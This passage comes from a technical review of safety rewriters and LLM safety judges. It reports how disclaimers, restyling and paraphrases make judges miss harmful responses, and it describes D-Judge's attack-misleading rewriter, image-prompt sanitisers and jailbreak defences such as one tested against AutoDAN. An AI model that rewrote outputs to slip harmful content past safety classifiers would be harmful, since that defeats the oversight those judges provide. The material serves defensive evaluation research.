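| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

The figures show the percentage of the 50 harmful responses that each judge missed. Each response counts for two percentage points, so small differences mean little, but the large ones are hard to dismiss. Rewriting the responses as stories tripled the HarmBench classifier's misses, although human labellers still recognised the harm. WildGuard was the most accurate of the four judges on the original responses but missed every harmful one once the passages were added. Its training on refusals probably explains much of that failure. Bulleted lists made all four judges slightly more accurate.

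The effect can also depend on where the benign text goes. ShieldGemma missed fewer harmful responses when a passage came at the end, but missed nearly all of them when passages came on both sides. The HarmBench classifier remained fairly reliable with the shorter passages, but its miss rate reached 94% when the added text was about 8,000 characters long. That test can't separate the effect of length from that of content, because a longer passage also contains more talk of safety.

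Length alone seems to matter less. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had a model lengthen replies without changing their meaning, win rates moved by at most two points. Adding a fake citation made replies look less safe to most judges, by up to eight points. The order of the two replies had the largest effect, up to 29 points, with Claude 3 Haiku favouring the second. Order can distort a judge's choice between two drafts, but a rewriter can't exploit it when the judge scores each draft alone.

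Zhou and colleagues separated additions that only set a tone, such as disclaimers and ethical reflections, from those that also made a claim. Tone-only additions flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, and at most 0.6% of any other LLM judge's. Most of the larger effects therefore came from sentences that arguably changed what the message as a whole asserted. The additions left the harmful content intact, however, and when annotators checked 100 flipped verdicts, including flips on refusals, they confirmed that the judge was wrong in 90. Some additions improved the verdicts; with a moralising ending, Llama Guard 4 caught 16 harmful replies that it had missed before and missed none that it had caught.

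Ordinary paraphrases can change verdicts too. *Guarding the Meaning* reports how often at least one paraphrase of a response flips a guard model's label, grouped by the guard's initial confidence. For responses that the guard confidently marked safe, the rate was below 1% in all six guards. For those it confidently marked unsafe, the rate ranged from 36% to 75%. If this pattern is general, a rewriter that tries several paraphrases will often get a blocked response through and will rarely get a passing one blocked. But round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that few responses were confidently marked unsafe.

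### The judge's own instructions

An LLM judge's rubric can make it more or less vulnerable. Zhou and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini with a second, shorter rubric, which had instructions to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and look only for specific, actionable harmful content. The short refusal then flipped 1.7% of verdicts, down from 19.9%. The first rubric already included a warning that a refusal followed by operational detail still counts as unsafe, but the warning alone did not prevent the flips.

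The wording of a rubric can also introduce errors. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave judges records of AI agents' actions and reworded the safety policy that the judges were to apply. Three annotators certified that the main rewordings kept the policy's meaning, but these rewordings changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the noise floor. Moving the policy's exceptions into their own section had the largest effect on three of the four judges. GPT-5.6-sol, a larger model tested separately, had no verdict changes beyond its noise floor.

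The four judges' decisions did depend on the policy's content. Switching from a strict to a lenient version changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, nearly all in the expected direction. But *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested 13 models and found that judges mostly keep to their own boundary between safe and unsafe even when instructed to use another. Judges may be better at relaxing a familiar standard than at adopting a different definition of safety.

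### A rewriter trained to move the score

The tests above used fixed additions, restyling or ordinary paraphrases. In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a rewriter specifically to change judges' scores, with an automatic check that the meaning stayed the same. They built it as a defence, and its main version makes text look more harmful, but it otherwise closely resembles a safety rewriter.

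D-Judge is a defence against multi-turn jailbreaks, in which an attacker leads a chatbot towards a forbidden answer over several messages. The attacker's software sends each reply to its own judge, which scores how close the reply comes to the goal. If the score doesn't beat the best so far, the software revises its message and tries again. It stops when a reply gets the top score. D-Judge rewrites the chatbot's replies before they leave the system, so the attacker's judge scores altered text. The software may then improve the wrong messages, or stop before the attack has worked because an altered reply got the top score.

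To build the training data, Gong and colleagues took 17,988 moderately harmful replies from a public dataset, because mid-range scores can move either way. A language model wrote ten versions of each reply, five meant to sound more harmful and five meant to sound less harmful. Llama Guard scored every version, and a separate model checked whether the original and the new version entailed each other.

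That comes to about 90,000 candidates in each direction. Of those written to sound less harmful, the direction in which a safety rewriter works, 59,092 passed the entailment check, and 53,826 of these (91%) lowered Llama Guard's score. Of those written to sound more harmful that passed the check, 94% raised the score.

Training had two stages. In the first, a small language model with 4 billion parameters learned from 64,902 pairs of versions of the same reply to turn the lower-scoring one into the higher-scoring one. In the second, the resulting rewriter learned from 44,635 preferences, each between two versions of one reply, with the higher-scoring version as the preferred one. The second stage used direct preference optimisation, which minimises

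−log σ(β · [log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))]).

Here y₁ is the preferred version and y₂ is the other. The term π gives the probabilities of the rewriter being trained, and π₀ gives its probabilities at the end of the first stage. The function σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^−z), and β is a constant that sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the rewriter makes y₁ more likely relative to y₂. The formula uses only the order of the two scores, so training doesn't depend on any one judge's scale.

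When the rewriter is in use, the entailment check tests every rewrite, and the rewriter tries again up to five times if one fails. The rewriter's instructions came from an automated search that rewarded instructions whose rewrites moved scores in the intended direction and passed the same check.

Gong and colleagues then tried the rewriter on three other models as judges, each with three grading scales. The table shows the share of all rewrites that both passed the entailment check and raised the judge's score. It leaves out replies that already had the top score.

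| Judge | 4-point scale | 5-point scale | 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 67.9% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.4% | 62.7% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.3% | 63.6% | 62.1% |

Only Llama Guard had scored the training data, so the effect carried over to judges that the rewriter had not trained against, including judges designed to assess jailbreaks, where success rates ranged from 56% to 59%. However, a one-point rise counts as a success, and the figures include any ordinary variation between runs. The 4-point scale was the hardest to influence. It has fewer steps, and its rubric focuses on actionable information, like the rubric that helped GPT-4o-mini.

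Training accounts for only part of the effect. GPT-4.1-mini, given optimised instructions but no extra training, reached 42% to 62% on the same nine combinations, one to nine points below the trained rewriter. The judges all seem sensitive to direct, unhedged wording, which a general model can produce on request. These results don't show whether judges also share blind spots that appear only during longer training.

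The misleading scores cut the average success rate of five multi-turn attack methods against GPT-4o from 58.3% to 8.6%. Gong and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the chatbot's original reply was harmful when the attack ended, so the rewriter couldn't improve the result just by fooling the evaluation. Against X-Teaming, the method that withstood the defence best, success fell from 73.0% to 17.0%. Part of this drop came from attackers stopping too soon. When they continued after reaching the top score, X-Teaming succeeded 30.8% of the time.

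A rewriter trained in the opposite direction, to make replies look less harmful, also worked. It reduced X-Teaming's success to 34.8% and raised the average number of refinement rounds the attacker needed from 7.6 to 10.4. Scores that are too low also mislead the attacker, so the defence doesn't depend on exaggerating harm.

Telling the judge about the defence hardly helped the attacker. When the judge was warned about rewriting and told to grade more strictly, X-Teaming succeeded 72.2% of the time without the defence and 17.0% with it. Such a warning doesn't specify which features to ignore or what the original reply said. Attackers' judges may also be unreliable to begin with, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that many judges performed close to random guessing on some models' outputs.

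### Does passing an entailment check prove equal meaning?

D-Judge's score shifts reveal errors in the judges only if the rewrites really mean the same as the originals. Gong and colleagues tested the entailment check on 100 rewrites from their dataset, half in each direction. Annotators decided whether each rewrite gave the same amount of actionable information as the original. The reported rates for precision (90%), recall (72%) and accuracy (73%) imply these counts:

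| | Same information | Different information |
|---|---|---|
| Check accepted | 54 | 6 |
| Check rejected | 21 | 19 |

The check accepted 6 of the 25 rewrites that had changed the information and rejected 21 of the 75 that had not. One in ten accepted rewrites was a mistake, but with only 60 accepted, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 20%. A much simpler check, which measured how similar numerical representations of the original and the rewrite were, did almost as well, with about seven mistakes among 60.

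An error rate of 10% is too low to explain the main result. Even if every wrongly accepted rewrite had raised the judge's score, those rewrites would account for at most 10 percentage points of the 45% to 70% in the table of judges. The error rate may be higher for the trained rewriter, though. The annotators saw rewrites from the training data, but the finished system retries until the check accepts a rewrite, so there are more chances for the check to accept one wrongly.

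The paraphrase experiment in *Guarding the Meaning* has a similar problem, because it relied on a language model to decide whether two sentences meant the same. On a standard set of sentence pairs rated by people, the model accepted 301 pairs, but 108 of them fell short of the required similarity, a precision of 64%. One published example pairs "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access". Llama Guard's safety score rose from 0.21 for the first sentence to 0.90 for the second, but the second allows authorised people to enter, so a different score may be reasonable. Some of the label flips probably reflect real changes in meaning.

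The question Gong and colleagues asked their annotators was also narrow, because a text can change in important ways while its actionable information stays the same. In one example from their dataset, the original reply says that some people pirate copyrighted material, names a few general methods and describes the penalties. The version written to sound more harmful instructs the reader to pirate it. Llama Guard's probability of harm rose from 0.47 to almost 1, and an LLM judge's score rose from 3 to 4 out of 5. The entailment check accepted the two texts as equivalent, although an instruction is neither true nor false and so can't strictly entail anything. A judge has good reason to rate encouragement to break the law as worse than a description of people breaking it.

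The version written to sound less harmful changes claims about what people do into claims about what they might do. The original entails this weaker version, but not vice versa, so a strict entailment check in both directions should have rejected it. The weaker version names the same methods and penalties, yet Llama Guard's probability of harm fell from 0.47 to 0.20.

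## Rewriting prompts before the model sees them

An input rewriter changes only the prompt, so its effect on harm depends on how the model responds to the new wording. Developers can score the rewritten prompt, which is quick, or score the model's output, which is slower but measures harm more directly. Researchers have tried both for image generators, where input rewriters are most developed.

### POSI, a rewriter rewarded for safe images

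In *Universal Prompt Optimizer for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a language model called POSI to rewrite prompts for Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. They took the prompts from I2P, a public collection of prompts that tend to produce sexual, violent or otherwise inappropriate images.

In the first stage, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote clean versions of 3,390 toxic prompts, and POSI learned to imitate them. In the second, POSI wrote its own versions of 842 other prompts, Stable Diffusion drew ten images from each, and POSI learned by reinforcement learning from the average of this reward:

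R = 5 − 5p + min(0.31, CLIP(x′, image)) − β · log(π(x′|x) / π₀(x′|x)).

Here x is the user's prompt, x′ is the rewrite, and p is the probability of inappropriate content according to Q16, an image classifier. The CLIP model measures how well an image matches a text. The last term is a KL penalty for diverging from π₀, POSI's first-stage version. It is meant to stop POSI from writing meaningless prompts that happen to score well.

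The CLIP term compares the image with the rewrite, not with the user's request. Wu and colleagues chose this because it made training more stable, and they argue that early rewrites stay close to the original anyway. But a rewrite about something else can still get the full 0.31 if the image matches it. Even the best possible match also adds less to the reward than lowering p from 0.50 to 0.43, which adds 0.35. Only the KL penalty is left to keep rewrites close to the request, and it pulls POSI towards a version trained on GPT-3.5 Turbo's rewrites. One of the examples GPT-3.5 Turbo was given to follow turned "the night of despair" into "The evening of happiness".

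Wu and colleagues tested POSI on 300 other I2P prompts, with ten images for each. Q16 or the nudity detector NudeNet flagged 49% of the images without rewriting and 24% with it. Because Q16 had supplied the reward, they also used MHSC, a safety classifier not used in training, which flagged 25% without rewriting and 13% with it. Both rates fell by about half, so POSI was not simply exploiting errors specific to Q16.

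The agreement is weaker when POSI is added to a system that is already fairly safe. Wu and colleagues combined POSI with Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which steers image generation away from unsafe content and has four strength settings.

| System | Q16 or NudeNet, without → with POSI | MHSC, without → with POSI |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion alone | 49% → 24% | 25% → 13% |
| SLD, weak | 39% → 18% | 21% → 11% |
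| SLD, medium | 29% → 13% | 16% → 11% |
| SLD, strong | 21% → 11% | 15% → 12% |
| SLD, maximum | 18% → 11% | 13% → 12% |

At the maximum strength, POSI removes over a third of what Q16 and NudeNet flag but almost nothing that MHSC flags. MHSC may flag about 11% of such images whatever they show, leaving nothing for POSI to remove, or the last improvements may be specific to Q16. Human labels would show which explanation is right, but Wu and colleagues used no human raters. On 30 prompts built from templates to provoke unsafe images, POSI did reduce the share of images MHSC flagged at the maximum strength, from 36% to 19%.

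The clearer problem is lost meaning. Wu and colleagues measured it with BLIP, another model that compares images with text, this time comparing each image with the original prompt. Adding POSI to methods such as SLD lowered the score by 12% on average, which they call marginal. The loss looks worse in their sample rewrites. POSI turned a "man committing armed robbery from the perspective of the bodega cat" into an "individual engaging in a friendly interaction with the bodega cat". It removed the skull from a prompt for a wine bottle and a skull made of smoke, though the skull was hardly dangerous. A request for a disturbing, creepy person became "Soaring into enlightenment, charcoal drawing, sketch".

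Wu and colleagues also wrote 20 prompts that the commercial generators DALL-E 3 and Midjourney both rejected. After POSI rewrote them, DALL-E 3 accepted 18 and Midjourney 19. The rewrites got past the companies' filters, but a jailbreak does that too, so the counts don't establish that the images were safe. The paper offers only a few examples as evidence of these images' safety.

### Safe prompts can produce unsafe images

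The same prompt can produce a safe image or an unsafe one, because the generator starts from random noise. *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generation via Inference-Time Prompt-Noise Optimization* (Peng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) measured this on 331 of the hardest I2P prompts. When Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated one image per prompt, Q16 flagged 73% of them. When it generated 40 per prompt and Q16 picked the safest, only 23% of the prompts still gave a flagged image. So for about half of the prompts, whether the image was flagged depended on the starting noise.

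Harmless words can also lead to harmful images because of associations in the training data. Peng and colleagues note that words such as "Japanese" or "Asian" could trigger sexual images in Stable Diffusion 1.5. A text classifier would be unlikely to flag either word.

POSI's two training stages give a rough measure of the gap between prompt safety and image safety. After the first stage, the rewriter had learned to write clean-sounding prompts but had received no image feedback. Q16 or NudeNet still flagged 38% of the resulting images, compared with 49% for the original prompts. The second stage added image feedback and reduced this to 24%. Wu and colleagues didn't publish MHSC's figure for the first stage, so it's unknown how much of the second stage's gain an independent judge would confirm.

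Scoring the image narrows the gap, but the score is only as good as the image classifier. Peng and colleagues found that Q16 classified only 45% of a nudity test set correctly, probably because its training images contained no explicit nudity. A rewriter could have exploited this by letting nudity through, but POSI seems not to have done so. On sexual prompts, the share of images that Q16 or NudeNet flagged fell from 50% after the first stage to 26% after the second, although the reward came from Q16 alone. A likely explanation is that the reward favoured blander scenes in general, which any judge would flag less often but which leave out part of what the user asked for.

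### Editing a prompt to satisfy a text classifier

*NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PromptSan, which relies mainly on the prompt's score. Stable Diffusion first converts each token of the prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. Xie and colleagues trained a small classifier for each type of harm to estimate the probability p that a prompt is harmful from these embeddings.

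One version of PromptSan edits the prompt itself. If p is above a threshold, the system calculates how strongly each token affects the loss L = −log(1 − p) and selects the most sensitive tokens. It then shifts their embeddings e in up to ten small steps:

e ← e − η · ∇L,

where ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η is the step size. The result is a set of numbers that need not correspond to any words, so nobody can read the edited prompt, and an entailment check can't be run on it.

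Xie and colleagues acknowledge that an edited prompt can pass the text classifier and still produce a harmful image. Their other version therefore adds an image classifier, and it appends a suffix of 20 learned embeddings to any prompt that the text classifier flags. During training, the image classifier scores the generated images and identifies which parts of the suffix matter most, and the text classifier determines how those parts change. One suffix covers a whole category of harm.

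Xie and colleagues generated images from the I2P prompts and counted exposed body parts with NudeNet, which they had not used in the optimisation. It found 659 with plain Stable Diffusion, 77 with the best of five competing methods, 43 with the edits and 38 with the suffix. This is good evidence that the edits and the suffix reduce nudity, but for violence, blood and other harms the paper shows only sample images. They report no similarity scores for harmful prompts and used no human raters, so some images may be safe only because the subject has disappeared.

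They did test harmless requests, using 30,000 captions of everyday photographs. The images matched the captions about as well as those from the competing methods, with a CLIP score of 30.7 compared with 29.4 to 31.3. But PromptSan doesn't change a prompt if the text classifier clears it. The test therefore mostly shows that the classifier rarely raises false alarms on plain captions, and provides little evidence about what happens to a harmless prompt that is flagged.

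When the two versions were combined, editing the prompt and then adding the suffix left 47 detections, but adding the suffix first left 201. Xie and colleagues suggest that the suffix misled the text classifier about the original prompt. That would be a clear case of learned text fooling a judge, but it can't be the full explanation. If fooling the classifier had only caused the edits to be skipped, the suffix would still have been in place and the count should have been close to 38. The published pseudocode for this combination, however, generates the image from the prompt without its suffix. If the experiment did the same, a fooled classifier would explain the 201 detections, because the generator would have received the original prompt with neither edits nor suffix.

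The edits were also less effective when the system could change every token, with detections rising from 43 to 71. Xie and colleagues think this happened because only a few words in most such prompts cause the problem. The increase would also fit the argument that a wider search finds more ways to lower the classifier's score without changing the image.

### Letting the rewriter look at the image

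POSI needs images for training, but in use it rewrites a prompt before the generator has produced an image. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (Jeon, Oh and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that reads both text and images. The model receives the original prompt and the latest image, then either keeps the image or writes a new prompt, for up to three rounds. It has no record of its earlier attempts.

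The model first learned from GPT-4.1's decisions on prompts and their images. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for each improvement in

R = 1 − p + β · CLIP(x, image),

with a bonus of 0.3 for keeping an image. The probability p again comes from Q16, but CLIP now compares the image with the user's original prompt x, which corrects the weakness in POSI's reward.

The table gives results for the same 300 I2P prompts. Jeon and colleagues took the figures for POSI's safety from the earlier paper.

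| System | Flagged by Q16 or NudeNet | Flagged by MHSC | BLIP match with original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 49% | 25% | – |
| POSI | 24% | 13% | 0.230 |
| Refinement, one round | 18% | 14% | 0.233 |
| Refinement, three rounds | 13% | 11% | 0.212 |

After one round, refinement is six points better than POSI on the measure that includes its training judge and one point worse on MHSC overall. The MHSC results differ by category, with more sexual images flagged after one round of refinement than with POSI (27% against 19%) but fewer violent ones (13% against 20%). On the template prompts, refinement still did better than POSI (20% against 26%). Further rounds lowered both safety measures but also moved the images further from the request.

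Jeon and colleagues wanted to avoid needless changes, but the smaller of their two models did poorly at this. Neither Q16 nor NudeNet flagged about half of the original images, yet the model left only 8% of prompts unchanged in the first round. It therefore rewrote at least 43% of the prompts even though their images had not been flagged. The larger model, with 7 billion parameters instead of 3 billion, left 37% unchanged and matched the original prompts better, at 0.245. The share of flagged images was almost the same, at 19%, so much of the smaller model's rewriting evidently did not improve safety.

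Raising the bonus for keeping an image, from 0.3 to 0.5, made the smaller model more willing to stop, but the share of flagged images after one round rose from 17% to 32%. Jeon and colleagues used no human raters. Neither they nor Wu and colleagues tested ordinary harmless prompts.

### Pushing harder on the same judge

Peng and colleagues' method, prompt-noise optimisation, is similar to rewriting but searches much more directly. It generates an image, calculates how small changes to the prompt's embedding and the random noise would affect Q16's score, makes those changes and tries again. It stops after 25 rounds or once Q16 rates the image at least 50% likely to be safe. They included this early stop partly to prevent overoptimisation.

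They compared it with GPT-4o, which they instructed to rewrite each prompt, avoiding a long list of subjects, including suffering, blood and weapons, while keeping as much of the meaning as possible. As an independent measure, they used four open vision-language models and counted an image as inappropriate if at least two classified it that way.

| Method | Flagged by Q16 | Flagged by the four models | CLIP match with original prompt |
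|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 43% | 31% | 27.3 |
| GPT-4o rewriting | 5% | 9% | 18.3 |
| Prompt-noise optimisation, small steps | 12% | 8% | 25.8 |
| Prompt-noise optimisation, large steps | 1% | 5% | 23.9 |

For the first two rows, Q16 also chose the safest of ten images, so its figures there overstate safety. GPT-4o was not trained against a judge, but its rewrites still matched the original prompt a third less well, so a general instruction to avoid unpleasant subjects is enough to make a rewriter bland.

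Peng and colleagues conclude that the four models' verdicts rule out overfitting to Q16. The last two rows support only a weaker conclusion. Moving from small to large steps removed over 90% of the images Q16 still flagged but less than 40% of those the other models flagged. Safety still improved on the independent measure, so the search had not reached the point where it does harm, but most of the extra gain on Q16 did not carry over. The images also matched the prompt less closely.

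Part of the difference may arise because the judges' standards vary widely. Q16 flagged 80% of images from UCE, another safety method, while the four models flagged only 25%. Peng and colleagues also optimised against MHSC and evaluated with Q16, and vice versa, and report consistent improvements in both cases. None of these checks involved human raters.

### Rewriting a prompt so that a language model refuses

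A rewriter can also make a model safer by making the harm in a prompt easier to recognise. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) describes one for language models. It targets attacks that keep rewording a refused request, using the model's replies as a guide, until the model answers. These prompts are often long and convoluted to hide their purpose, so the rewriter first learns to turn them back into the plain harmful requests behind them. A classifier that scored only the prompt might well rate the rewritten version as more dangerous, even though the model is now more likely to refuse it.

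Reinforcement learning then adjusts the rewriter according to the model's reply y. For a harmful request, the reward is

S(y, d) − max[(S(y, r) − S(r, d)) / (1 − S(r, d) + ε), 0],

where S measures similarity between two texts, d is a reference refusal, r is a reference answer and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The first part rewards replies that resemble the refusal. The second penalises a reply that is closer to the answer than the refusal itself is. For harmless requests, d and r swap places. The proxy is therefore resemblance to a sample text, and no safety judge takes part.

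The rewriter also keeps learning while in use. Whenever the model's reply contains one of 208 refusal phrases, the system treats the prompt as harmful and updates the rewriter to make refusal more likely. An attacker who sends many similar prompts could push these updates too far in one direction. To prevent this, Kaneko and colleagues split each update g into a part that repeats the direction of past updates, g∥, and a part that is new, g⊥, and apply

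g′ = 0.01 · g∥ + g⊥.

Under this design, if the model refuses a harmless request by mistake, the system counts the request as harmful and learns to encourage the same mistake. Kaneko and colleagues counter this by mixing examples from the original training data, both harmful and harmless, into the updates.

AutoDAN, an attack that evolves its prompts with a genetic algorithm, succeeded against GPT-4o mini 67% of the time without a defence, as judged by Llama Guard. The rewriter reduced this rate to 40% without online updates and 23% with them. Prompt Restoration, an earlier defence, reduced it to 45%. Kaneko and colleagues left AutoDAN out of the rewriter's earlier training, so the result doesn't depend on prior exposure to the attack.

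Llama Guard played no part in the reward, so it is an independent judge, but it is not ideal for this rewriter. The reward favours refusal wording, and in tests by Zhou and colleagues such wording flipped 8.3% of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts. An effect of that size could explain only a small part of the fall from 67% to 23%.

Kaneko and colleagues report that the rewriter also improved replies to harmless requests, compared with both the undefended models and other defences. They mixed harmless and harmful prompts in random order, so this result includes any side effects of the online updates. They say this is because a clear, concise prompt makes a harmful request easier to refuse and an ordinary one easier to answer. They measured quality by perplexity (how predictable a text is) relative to reference answers written by people. This doesn't test whether the rewritten prompt still matched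 what the user wanted to know.

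## Rewriting outputs, and what is lost besides harm

An output rewriter changes the text the user reads, so a judge can score that text and not just the prompt that leads to it. However, the rewriter can also spoil an answer that had nothing wrong with it. Researchers have carefully checked whether output rewriters remove harm, but have been less careful about checking what else they remove.

### Aligner

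Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained a small language model to correct the answers of larger ones. Each training example consists of a question x, an original answer y₀ and a corrected answer y₁. Several open models wrote the original answers. GPT-4, Llama 2 70B Chat and human annotators then revised them to be more helpful, harmless and honest, but kept any answer that already met these standards. Training minimises

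−log μ(y₁ | y₀, x),

where μ is the probability that the corrector gives to the corrected answer. Before this stage, Ji and colleagues trained the corrector on examples in which the "correction" was identical to the original, so that it would first learn to copy. They reasoned that fixing an answer is easier than writing one, which would let a small model correct a much stronger one.

Aligner's training uses no safety judge. The model imitates examples instead of maximizing a score, so it has little opportunity to learn a judge's quirks, though its rewrites can still lose some of the original answer's meaning.

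Ji and colleagues placed the same corrector behind 11 models without retraining it. On two sets of safety questions, the corrector's 7-billion-parameter version improved helpfulness by 21.9% and harmlessness by 23.8% on average. (The 68.9% gain in helpfulness in the paper's abstract comes from separate tests of empathy and reasoning.) A few scores fell, including the helpfulness of Llama 2 70B Chat, which dropped by 6.6% on one of the safety sets.

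Gong and colleagues, who developed the rewriting defence D-Judge, later tested Aligner on ordinary tasks for comparison. They had it rewrite GPT-4's answers to IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length. GPT-4's original answers followed every instruction in 77% of the prompts, but the rewritten answers did so in only 39%. On MT-Bench, where an LLM judge grades answers out of 10, the average fell from 8.99 to 8.21. Scores fell most on extracting information from a text, from 9.38 to 7.40, and barely changed on the humanities. In return, Aligner lowered the average success rate of five multi-turn attacks on GPT-4o from 58.3% to 47.3%.

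The benchmark prompts were harmless, so an ideal corrector would have copied nearly every answer. Constant rewriting can't fully explain Aligner's lower score, because D-Judge also rewrites every answer and still scored 77% on IFEval. But D-Judge's rewrites, unlike Aligner's, have to pass an entailment check. Aligner also learned to make answers more helpful as well as safer, and a change that improves the content can break the format the user asked for. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, but IFEval leaves little room for biased grading.

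### Judging corrected answers

*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (Azmat, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) compares five correctors, of which three were trained to correct outputs and two were general instruction-following models.

Azmat and colleagues first measured how well the correctors detect harm. Two of the trained correctors, ethical-aligner and w2s-aligner, don't label answers as harmful or safe, but they should return a safe answer unchanged. The researchers therefore counted an answer as flagged if the corrector's output shared too few word sequences with it. On one test set, where about 17% of the answers were harmful, the published error rates imply that ethical-aligner substantially reworded 99% of the harmless answers and w2s-aligner 22%. The third, granite-aligner, classifies each answer as harmful or not before correcting it, and it wrongly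 flagged only about 2% of the harmless answers.

Azmat and colleagues then compared each corrected answer with the original, using two panels of three models each. The first panel, made up of LLM judges, had to choose the answer free of harmful content. The second, made up of reward models, scored general quality. The table shows how often each panel's majority preferred the corrected answer, first for prompts from a safety dataset (SafeRLHF) and then from a benchmark built on real users' requests (RewardBench 2).

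| Corrector | Safety prompts, harm judges | Safety prompts, reward models | Users' prompts, harm judges | Users' prompts, reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| granite-aligner | 99.6% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 92.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 98.7% | 96.8% | 96.6% | 77.1% |
| w2s-aligner | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89.2% | 73.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 91.6% | 90.2% | 93.1% | 78.4% |
| ethical-aligner | 61.4% | 51.4% | 34.9% | 22.5% |

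For the top four correctors, the panels of harm judges and reward models nearly agreed on the safety prompts, but on the users' prompts the reward models preferred the correction 7 to 19 percentage points less often. Some corrections judged less harmful were therefore probably worse answers. Neither panel tested whether the corrected answer kept the original's content, although Azmat and colleagues list preserving the core message as one of a corrector's aims. The original answers were also easy to beat because they came from base models, which are not trained to follow instructions.

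Agreement within the panels was low. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.28 for the harm judges and 0.43 for the reward models. Alpha is hard to interpret when nearly every verdict is the same, as with granite-aligner, because a few dissenting votes can bring it close to zero.

In 2026, Campbell and colleagues did a similar evaluation of their system, which sends each harmful response to a corrector for that type of harm. Two LLM judges compared the original response with the correction on that type of harm. The trained correctors did well, but the same Granite models did about as well without the extra training. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on harm alone might miss whether a response is still relevant to the prompt.

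Their training data makes this a real concern. They paired each unsafe response with a separate safe response to the same prompt and treated the second as a correction of the first, although it was not an edited version. In one example, a user asks for help with a question about psychology. The unsafe response starts to explain how to manipulate someone, and the "correction" offers to help and asks what the question is. A corrector trained on such pairs learns to replace a response without learning to keep its good parts.

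### Detoxifying language models

The longest record of optimising text against a safety judge comes from work on toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language likely to drive people out of a discussion. An early and detailed study, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), examined what happens when a language model gets very good scores from a toxicity classifier. One of its methods selects among outputs by score, as many rewriting systems do, although the study did not cover rewriters themselves.

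They started with a model of 1.4 billion parameters and tried three methods. The first removed training documents that Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold left 22% of the documents. The second filtered outputs with a different classifier. It sampled up to four continuations of a prompt and returned the first with a very low score, or the lowest-scoring one if none was low enough. The third adjusted the model's internal calculations to steer it away from text that a small classifier predicted to be toxic.

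To measure the result, they generated 25 continuations of each prompt and counted how often at least one got a Perspective score above 0.5.

| System | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 87% | 44% |
| Strictest data filter | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| Both filters | 8% | 1% |
| Both filters and steering | 8% | 1% |

Welbl and colleagues also had at least three annotators rate each of 300 continuations from each system. Systems with lower Perspective scores generally had lower human toxicity ratings too, so most of the improvement was real.

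After strong detoxification, human raters found no harm in most of the continuations that still had Perspective scores above 0.75. This is partly because precision falls when harmful text becomes rare. But the false alarms also had a pattern, since 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 after the strictest data filtering contained the word "gay".

These errors are false alarms. Once they make up most of the remaining high scores, a developer who keeps lowering the score is mainly removing harmless text, much of it about particular groups of people. Welbl and colleagues doubted that lowering the score further would make the output less toxic to human readers.

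### Lost topics and dialects

Removing toxic training data also made the model worse at predicting text, which researchers measure as loss (higher is worse). With the strictest filter, the model performed about as well as one less than a third of its size. Its loss rose by 34% on the most toxic documents, which was largely intended, but also by 7% on the least toxic ones. Human raters still found the detoxified models' continuations almost as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt as before.

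Filtering made the models worse at predicting text about some groups than others. The standard model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on the sentences about women. Loss on text about Hispanic Americans was the lowest of any ethnic group before filtering and rose the most after it. The standard model was already worse at predicting tweets in African American English, which made up only 0.07% of its training documents, than tweets in a dialect associated with white Americans, and filtering widened the gap.

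The classifier also overestimated the model's toxicity in this dialect. Welbl and colleagues used the tweets as prompts and again counted how often at least one of 25 continuations scored as toxic. After detoxification, the rate was 22% for African American English and 14% for the other dialect. Human raters, who labelled 100 continuations for each dialect, gave average toxicity ratings of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, a difference well within the margin of error. A rewriter optimised against such a classifier could be rewarded for changing harmless African American English, for instance by making it sound more like standard English.

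Average loss can hide this kind of damage when a system filters outputs instead of training data. Suppose a filter accepts any given text with a probability of at least ε. Filtering can then reduce a text's probability to no less than ε times what it was, so for a text of n tokens the loss per token rises by at most

−(ln ε) / n.

With ε = 0.01 and n = 100, the limit is 0.046. A filter that rejected 99% of texts about women would hardly affect the average, even though the system would almost never produce one. A developer therefore has to count the texts a system still produces about each group and in each dialect.

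### Measuring meaning

Researchers who build detoxification rewriters usually compare the rewrite with the original by embedding similarity. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, a and b, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

Cosine similarity compares two texts as lists of numbers and is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. BERTScore, another common measure, matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other and averages the results. Both measure how much two texts resemble each other, not whether they make the same claims.

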